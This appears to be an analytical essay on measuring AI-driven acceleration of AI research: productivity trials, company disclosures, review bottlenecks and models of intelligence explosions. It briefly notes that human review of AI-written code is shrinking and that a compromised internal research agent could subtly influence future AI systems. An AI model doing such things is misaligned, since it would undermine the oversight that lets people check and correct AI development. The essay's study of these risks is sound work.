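*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall. The speedup was 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and the programmer who seemed to benefit most was 25% faster. These figures are consistent with METR's explanation, but no reanalysis can include the tasks that people never submitted.

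METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models bring "material acceleration", though METR has called its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, trials in which everyone does the same task, and trials that assign each person to work either with or without AI throughout. In its later pilot with a fine-tuning script, all participants had AI and only the model differed. This design gives people no reason to refuse to take part, but it can measure only how much better one model is than another. As of mid-November 2026, METR's research notes listed no newer trial comparing work with AI to work without it.

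### A company that tried to double its output

Without a new trial, the best recent evidence comes from companies' records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. The company did not limit the use of AI tools, so the paper treats the company's results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

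In April 2026, active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests each, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. The study therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Its preferred estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold. Only about 12% of that increase came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

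Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the estimate is less reliable than one from a randomized trial. For example, developers with a lot to do may use AI more. Two other statistical methods, which compared AI users only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods may understate a gain that grows over time.

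The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a numerical target. Bug fixes and new features also increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. With AI, developers' output rose by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, also used mature projects.

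The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same. These figures are weak evidence of steady quality because people were checking the code less closely. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

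If reviewers become more lenient, they may merge worse code at the same rate as before. Reversals are a better check because they happen later, but they miss flaws that nobody has noticed or that make the code harder to change. He et al. found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out a gradual decline.

### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect of AI from writing code to releasing software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because some developers from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

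The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work unattended. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure of output | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
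| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work needed at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. Zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all, so 0.25 means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time.

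AI can speed up coding more than it speeds up the release of a whole feature. Suppose a feature takes 12 working days from the first line of code to release. With AI, coding is ten times as fast, testing takes half as long, and the release process stays the same. Review takes 20% longer, which is about how much longer AI-written pull requests took at He and colleagues' company.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI | Speedup from the start of coding to the end of this step |
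|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 5 | 0.5 | 10 times |
| Testing it and preparing a pull request | 1 | 0.5 | 6 times |
| Review, including changes | 3 | 3.6 | 2.0 times |
| Final checks and release | 3 | 3 | 1.6 times |

When an engineer codes ten times faster, the user gets the feature in 7.6 days instead of 12. Even if coding took no time, the user would still wait 7.1 days.

Faster coding can also create a backlog of features waiting for review. Suppose a team used to write four features a week and its reviewers could handle five. If the engineers start writing 12, the team can release only five, or 25% more than before, and the backlog grows by seven a week. The company in He et al.'s study avoided such a backlog mainly by having AI do reviews.

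Elsewhere, much AI-written code seems to be merged without outside review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, though someone may have read them without leaving a comment. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. In the example, skipping review would cut the feature's delivery time from 7.6 days to four, at the risk of releasing more faults.

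Demirer and colleagues average each person's percentage change, so their figures give a lot of weight to occasional programmers. Someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. Agents that work alongside a programmer increased commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. A full-time engineer's gain in coding will therefore probably be smaller than the headline figure.

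The number of releases is an imperfect measure too. If teams put more features into each release, a 30% increase would understate the gain. The 30% figure also covers only developers who had made releases before they adopted AI.

It is even harder to tell whether the extra software is useful. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the total number of new apps has risen since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not increase in any of the four. The additional apps may be low quality, or users may need time to find them.

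Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap between AI's share of the code and the gain in output in a different set of developers. For *Who is using AI to code?*, they trained a program to recognize AI-written code and applied it to the work of 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised developers' output of code by only 3.6%. AI's share of the code is therefore a poor guide to how much faster people work, since developers would have written much of that code without AI.

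### Engineers at AI organizations

The studies described so far cover software in general, though some of the projects may involve AI. None measures the time AI researchers spend choosing experiments or waiting for training runs. The few studies of people who work on AI have weaker designs and also mostly measure coding.

In an analysis for METR (2026), Amy Deng used 5,305 records of seven METR technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model read a condensed version of each record and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful results without AI. Deng divided that estimate by the time the person had spent working with the agent. She measured this time by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message, and counted each period only once even if several agents were running.

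The seven people's time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Deng considers these figures soft upper bounds on how much AI increased their productivity, and the true gain is probably much lower.

One reason is that people use AI for only part of the day, and mostly on tasks where they expect it to do well. If a researcher spends four hours coding with AI at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall gain is 20/8, or 2.5-fold. This is only a rough bound, because AI might also help the same person a lot with work other than coding.

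People also take on work they would otherwise have skipped, as with Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic, so the time saved overstates the value gained. When one METR employee went through eight pull requests, about 47% of the estimated hours were for work they would not have done without AI.

The model's time estimates also tend to be too high. People usually work in their own specialities, where they are faster than the general engineer assumed in the estimates. Deng compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones. They typically differed by a factor of two or three, and the model's were usually longer. When several employees estimated how much time they had saved, every answer was lower than the corresponding result from the analysis.

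The person with the 13-fold saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. Running agents in parallel may bring a real gain that METR's one-task-at-a-time trials could not measure, but this person may also have done more low-value work.

Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to study engineers who build an AI system. It analysed merged pull requests from 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days produced code that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI. A year earlier the share was 2%, but that figure is based on only 101 working days.

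On three quarters of the days in 2026, the estimated work came to less than 12 hours. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different. Three models made the estimates, and for a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the study, 17% of their pull requests contained traceable AI-written code. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such code, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand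 lines on all kinds of code.

Codex is the closest of these cases to the one-day test, because a better scaffold counts as a better AI system. Its engineers sometimes produce more than a day's worth of human coding in a day. But Epoch AI estimated only the work that went into the code, and did not test whether the new code improved Codex.

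## AI companies' figures on automating their own research

Only the companies that build frontier models can observe the whole development cycle, and in 2026 they published more about it than before. Their figures cover activity (how much of the work AI does), output (how much more the staff produce), autonomy (how little human help the AI needs) and speed (how fast the models improve). None of these figures shows how many days it takes to build a model's successor.

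### Code counts and staff surveys

Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's code, and the remainder includes files that no person typed either. Company leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

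Google's published share is lower, at 50% of new code. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues attributed that figure to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the share may well have risen since. But much of Google's code runs products such as Search and Maps, so comparing the shares doesn't show which company has automated more of its AI research.

The same share can also go with very different gains in output. Suppose a team of engineers used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 80 lines a day and the engineers write 20, Claude's share is 80% and output hasn't changed. If the engineers still write 100 lines and Claude adds 400, the share is again 80%, but output has grown fivefold.

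Anthropic's count of merged code per engineer, which does measure output, stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. This increase is hard to reconcile with the 80% figure for Claude's share of the code. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800, of which up to 160 would not be Claude's. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude are unlikely to type more code than before, so much of that remainder is probably automatically generated or Claude's uncredited work.

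Anthropic says human review of the extra code has become a new bottleneck. Claude now reviews proposed changes too. In a retrospective test, its reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat website.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The wording excludes the low-value extra work that inflates some other estimates. Anthropic still expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report also cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

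By October, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The ratings came from interviews and informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR itself estimated that the company's pace had doubled.

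### What "leads" means in Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented the R&D Automation Index, a measure of autonomy. The index applies Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 to the company's own research and labels the levels AL0 to AL5. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "Leads," AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

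Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so AL3, where a person directs the AI closely, was still the most common level, at about two thirds of the work. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

At AL4, a person can still decide what to study and leave Claude to carry out the research, whereas in everyday English whoever leads research makes that decision. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* stresses that Anthropic does not claim Claude can build its successor independently.

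Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI's work. There is also no standard method, so the 26% is hard to compare with another company's figure. The records could also bias the result, because an agent can log everything it does, while a researcher may spend a morning deciding which experiment to drop and write only a single line about it.

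Even if the 26% figure were exact, it would be compatible with very different research speeds. Suppose 100 tasks each used to take a person one day. If people now spend half a day on each of the 26 tasks that Claude leads and a full day on each of the others, the total is 87 days, a labour uplift of 1.15. If they spend a tenth of a day on each of the 26 and half a day on each of the others, the total is 39.6 days, an uplift of 2.5. Neither total includes the time people spend waiting for experiments and training.

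Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research will plausibly be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to hand over as the first quarter was.

Much of the remaining work requires judgement, and Anthropic has published one test of it. The company found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's step with the researcher's. It rated the model's step as better in 51% of cases for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

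At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions beat that choice only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose well nine times out of ten, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would improve on their choices about 24% of the time (0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 20). The team would also have to recognize which suggestions to accept without knowing how the session would end.

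### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI defines its "automated research intern" as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it.

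The "few days" in the definition refer to human working time, so a system could qualify whether it took an hour or a week. It could also qualify while needing a lot of help, because the definition allows human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Needing intervention can cause long delays. If an agent gets stuck at two in the morning and nobody answers until nine, the team loses seven of the 24 hours in a one-day test.

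The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes how much progress OpenAI's data show. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read the company's results on real research tasks as flat. In a later article on AI charts, he found some growth, but much less than forecasters had predicted. His analysis counts against treating OpenAI's milestone as evidence of rapid acceleration, but it doesn't refute the company's announcement, because a system can reach a fixed standard even if it is improving slowly.

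Naam's reading also has a weakness, because staff may give agents harder tasks of the same nominal length as the agents improve. The success rate could then stay level while the agents became more useful. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can affect its chart of Claude's success rates. On that chart, success on the most open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026, though Claude was again the judge. OpenAI could test Naam's reading by running each new model on the same set of old research tasks.

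### Two disclosures about speed in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence of how quickly one company's models are improving. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal benchmark scores, training data and computing, and interviewed about 15 key staff. The main public evidence for its estimate that the pace of improvement doubled is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

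Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. However, Infobae notes that the 1.9 might be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Cotra nevertheless thinks the findings imply that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

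*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a history of the company's pretraining. It reports models' log-perplexity on OpenAI's internal code, the same kind of loss that the NanoGPT speedrun uses. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce important results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

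Progress on this measure accelerated steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. The companies and measures differ, so both could be right, but an outsider could not have identified the different causes from the two rising curves alone.

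Pretraining loss also misses a lot of progress. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2 scored close to GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and could do far more. Most of the improvement came from post-training, particularly from teaching models to reason. Mowshowitz also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

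### Why none of the figures gives a build time

| Type | Figure | What is missing for a build time |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code at Anthropic (May 2026) | Whether the work got done any sooner |
| Activity | AI wrote 50% of new code at Google (early 2026) | Which of that code served AI development |
| Activity | About 30,000 agents at work at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform (August 2026) | How long their projects took |
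| Output | Eight times as much merged code per engineer at Anthropic as in 2024 (second quarter of 2026) | Time spent on experiments and training |
| Output | Anthropic staff's estimates of 4 times (March 2026) and 12 times (October 2026) | The effect on the whole development cycle |
| Autonomy | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D (August 2026) | How long the work took |
| Autonomy | OpenAI's research intern does tasks that take a person a few days (September 2026) | How long the system takes, including waits for help |
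| Speed | Anthropic's capability index is growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | When work on each model began |
| Speed | OpenAI's pretraining loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for a recent model | When work on each model began, and all of post-training |

The speed figures come closest, but a rate of improvement doesn't determine how long each model takes. Suppose a company used to finish a model every six months, and each scored 10 points higher than the last on an index. If it now finishes one every three months with the same gain, the index rises twice as fast. The index would rise just as fast if each model still took six months but gained 20 points.

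The time between finished models doesn't show how long each took to build either. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models completed training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, about one every month or two. But a company can work on several models at once. If three teams each take six months and start a month apart, the company will finish a model a month for three months. With enough teams, it could finish one every day even if each took six months.

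Counts of agent hours have a similar problem, because the elapsed time depends on how many agents run at once. In a safety experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing, while two researchers recovered 23% in about a week. Ten agents working continuously in parallel would take a little over three days to log 800 hours, and 40 would take less than one day. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size commercial models.

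### Records that would help

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how far AI companies have automated their research, how much computing they give to experiments that AI directs, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. They also found no system disclosed so far that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

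Anthropic's index now provides a figure on the first subject, but the other two remain mostly undisclosed. Anthropic reported that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D computing in one week of July 2026, and 12% of the computing for AI-driven research. These shares don't show how much computing AI-directed experiments used in total.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, several of which would help explain a change in build time. A record of how researchers spend their time would show whether AI had shortened the human part of the cycle or only shifted people's time from coding to checking. A breakdown of computing use would show how much goes to experiments and how much to final training runs. The capital share (the share of research spending that goes to computing and other capital instead of staff) would rise if machines were replacing labour. Randomized comparisons of work with and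 without AI would help separate AI's effect from other causes.

These metrics would describe how a company builds its models, but supporting a claim that it built a better one within a day also requires dates. For each model, the company would have to record when work on its new ideas began, when each training run started and ended, and when the team finished its own tests. It would also have to record what earlier work the team built on and how the old and new models scored on the same tests. The Olmo 3 team published some of this information for an open model, including the 56 days from the start of training to evaluation. Frontier companies presumably keep similar records, since they have to schedule expensive computing, but they publish very few of them.

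### The case for secrecy

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the company's heavy redaction of METR's study in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promises a report with the company's own analysis in the coming weeks.

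His argument is strong for research methods. If Anthropic described a technique that halved the cost of its experiments, competitors could start copying it at once. The argument is much weaker for build times, because a competitor would learn little about how to build a model in 60 days from knowing that one took 70. Still, anyone who knows the size of a computing cluster and the length of a training run can estimate how much computing the model needed, and regular build times would help competitors predict the next release. Publishing the dates several months after a release would remove much of this advantage for competitors.

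OpenAI judged the trade-off differently and published its pretraining losses. It acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify this.

Secrecy can also mislead the public. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Readers could not have discovered this from the public report alone. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment appeared. Such a company has reason to look fast to investors and careful to regulators, so the figures it chooses to publish could overstate or understate the acceleration.

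Confidential reporting would avoid some of these problems. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive metrics privately and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. But there are so few frontier developers that even totals could reveal a company's figures. If a government published the average build time for three companies, any two could calculate the third's by sharing their own. Some records should probably stay private. A list of each AI agent's permissions would help attackers as well as auditors, and Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who compromised an internal research agent could subtly influence future AI systems.

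The US think tank IFP wants companies to publish information on trends in automated AI R&D, and wants Congress to require them to be transparent about how they manage its risks. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor metrics such as those in its September post. These evaluators could record when work on each model starts and ends, and later publish how many days it took without describing the methods.

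## How short the time between AI generations can become

The companies' figures don't include build times, but a simple calculation shows how far AI could shorten them. The limit depends on how long a company has to wait for training and tests, and on whether better AI systems also shorten that wait.

### The limit set by waiting

If AI makes a share *p* of the development cycle *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole cycle becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a 180-day cycle with 120 days of labour and 60 days of unavoidable training and testing, so *p* is two thirds.

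| Speed of labour | Labour | Training and testing | Whole cycle | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 120 days | 60 days | 180 days | 1 |
| 2 times | 60 days | 60 days | 120 days | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 12 days | 60 days | 72 days | 2.5 |
| 100 times | 1.2 days | 60 days | 61.2 days | 2.9 |
| Infinitely fast | 0 days | 60 days | 60 days | 3 |

Making the labour ten times as fast saves 108 of its 120 days. Infinitely fast labour would save only 12 more, leaving 60 days of waiting in each generation. To finish in one day, the company would also have to eliminate at least 59 days of waiting. If it cut the waiting to 12 hours, people and AI would have to work 240 times as fast to fit the 120 days of labour into the other 12 hours.

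The formula limits how often a company can finish a model, but not how much better each model is. A company could use its faster labour to test more ideas and put all the successful ones into one training run. This could make a 60-day wait compatible with some of the multipliers in AI 2027, but probably not with the largest. At 180 times the ordinary pace, each 60-day generation would need to include almost 30 years of ordinary progress.

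### Four ways to shorten the wait

The 60 days are unavoidable only if training and testing stay as they are. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes several ways training and testing could change.

Companies could save time by running smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. If small models predict the results of large ones well enough, a trial that takes an hour can replace one that takes a week. But small trials can miss methods that only help large models, as in the NanoGPT speedrun.

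Training could also become more efficient. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain in efficiency lets a developer cut training time to a third and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. A two-month run would then take 20 days. After three more rounds like this, a run would take less than a day.

Four such rounds would require efficiency to rise 810,000-fold (30⁴). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, four rounds would take more than 14 years. A developer that used every gain for speed would need only a 60-fold improvement, which would take about four and a half years. However, those gains would not make its models any better.

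So far, frontier developers have mostly chosen larger models over shorter training runs. Eth and Davidson expect that to change if progress becomes very fast, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. The length of today's runs is therefore weak evidence of how short runs could become.

A third option is to keep the pretrained model and improve only its post-training or scaffold, as Cursor does in its five-hour updates. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often raised a particular skill as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a 100-fold increase would. Nobody knows how long such gains would continue without new pretraining.

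The fourth option is to choose experiments better. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, pick the most informative trials and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. If a project needs 20 three-day trials in sequence, the team waits 60 days. Reducing that to eight trials through better choices would shorten the wait to 24 days.

This depends on research taste, which the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of taste among the reasons human labour could remain a bottleneck. In that case, extra AI labour would help less and less, because the agents would be waiting for people to decide what to try. In his statement in ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

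Shortening one kind of wait also makes the others a larger share of the total. Suppose the 60 days consist of 45 days of training and 15 of testing. Training three times as fast reduces the total to 30 days. Another threefold speedup in training reduces it to 20, and testing then takes up three quarters of the time.

### Why progress speeds up or fades

Better AI systems can also speed up work on their successors. But the easiest improvements usually come first, so each new improvement takes more research. Forethought illustrates the balance between these effects with an imaginary laboratory where AI researchers each write one paper a month, and enough papers double the efficiency of the software. The number of chips stays fixed, so each doubling lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers.

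| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if progress fades | Time | Papers needed if progress accelerates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

In both cases the work gets harder. Because the workforce only doubles each time, progress slows if each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the last, and accelerates if it needs less than twice as many. In the accelerating case, the times never add up to more than eight months, however many doublings there are, so the model implies infinite progress by then. Physical limits would stop the real process earlier.

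Forethought expresses this balance as *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Each doubling of software then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Because the workforce has also doubled, it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in days | Total for a 32-fold improvement |
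|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 30, 61, 122, 243, 487 | 942 days |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
| 1 | The same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 152 days |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 30, 21, 15, 11, 8 | 85 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 74 days |

Progress can be fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. With an *r* of 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. Even with an *r* above 1, software may have to improve a great deal before it can double in a day. If *r* is 3, a doubling takes less than a day once software is 256 times as good as it was at the start. If *r* is 1.2, software first has to become about a billion times as good, and *r* would probably fall below 1 before then as the software approached its physical limits.

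### The effect of fixed computing power

Researchers estimate *r* from how quickly software has improved and how much research effort has grown. Forethought cites estimates by Epoch AI of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for learning games from less data. These estimates leave out better post-training and most new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raise their best guess to between 1 and 4.

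They then lower *r* to between 0.5 and 2, because the estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly. More chips allow more and larger experiments. They also let researchers look for methods that work only at the new scale, where the easy ideas are still untried. If the number of chips stays fixed, researchers may run out of easy ideas. With an *r* of 1.4, each doubling takes 18% less time than the last, but if fixed computing power halves *r* to 0.7, each takes 35% more.

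However, more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. This helps less if experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. In that case, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the limited data available would rule out runaway progress from software alone. They can't tell whether experiments do have to grow this way.

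Their September 2026 paper has an unusual range of co-authors, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and conclude that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible.

Their main calculation starts after AI has fully automated AI R&D. It uses estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research and assumes no other bottleneck appears. Software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

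The underlying estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three areas the 90% range includes values below 1. The calculation also implies that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast. In the standard economic model, the speed at most doubles, because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. If the speed exactly doubled and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take nearly two years.

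Even at ten times today's pace, six months of progress would take 18 days. By the paper's formula, the pace would rise from ten to 180 times today's in less than two months, at which point six months of progress would take a day. But the formula assumes that every improvement immediately helps produce the next one, whereas a new model has to finish training before it can do research.

### Generation time and the one-day floor

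A later Forethought paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), takes this delay into account. Ord treats progress as a series of separate steps, calls the time needed for each step the generation time, and works out the conditions under which the steps could lead to infinite progress by a fixed date. Few people expect literally infinite progress, but such a process could explain a very large rise in ability before it reached some limit.

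Ord proves that such a runaway requires generation times to shrink so quickly that their sum stays finite, and gains to add up without limit. As an example, the table shows when each generation would be finished if the first took 64 days and each later one took half as long as the one before. It also shows how the result changes if no generation can take less than a day.

| Generations finished | Day, with no floor | Day, with a one-day floor |
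|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 7 | 127 | 127 |
| 10 | 127.9 | 130 |
| 100 | Just under 128 | 220 |
| 245 | Just under 128 | 365 |

Without a minimum time per generation, the company would finish infinitely many generations before day 128, but with a one-day minimum, its pace settles at one a day. If each generation is 10% better than the last, the AI's ability doubles about once a week, which is extremely fast but no longer accelerating. Progress could keep accelerating if the gains grew from one generation to the next, but a finite number of finite gains can't produce infinite progress.

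The time between generations can shrink towards zero too slowly to produce a runaway in Ord's sense. Suppose the generations take 60 days, then 30, 20, 15, 12 and so on (60 divided by the generation's number). The 60th takes exactly one day and ends on about day 281. The total time still grows without limit as more generations follow, so there is no date by which progress becomes infinite. A company could therefore build a better system every day without starting such a runaway.

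Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, better pretraining takes months, and a new method of making chips can take decades. Fast improvement loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. For instance, an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold will probably run out of improvements if its underlying model stays the same.

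He considers it plausible that progress will speed up as AI takes over research, hold steady at a much faster rate once generation times can't get any shorter, and finally level off. That could still be dangerous, because if AI sped up progress tenfold and the pace never rose again, society would face a decade of ordinary AI progress every year.

Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Time per doubling, the more common measure, can be misleading here, because it also falls when each generation brings a bigger improvement.

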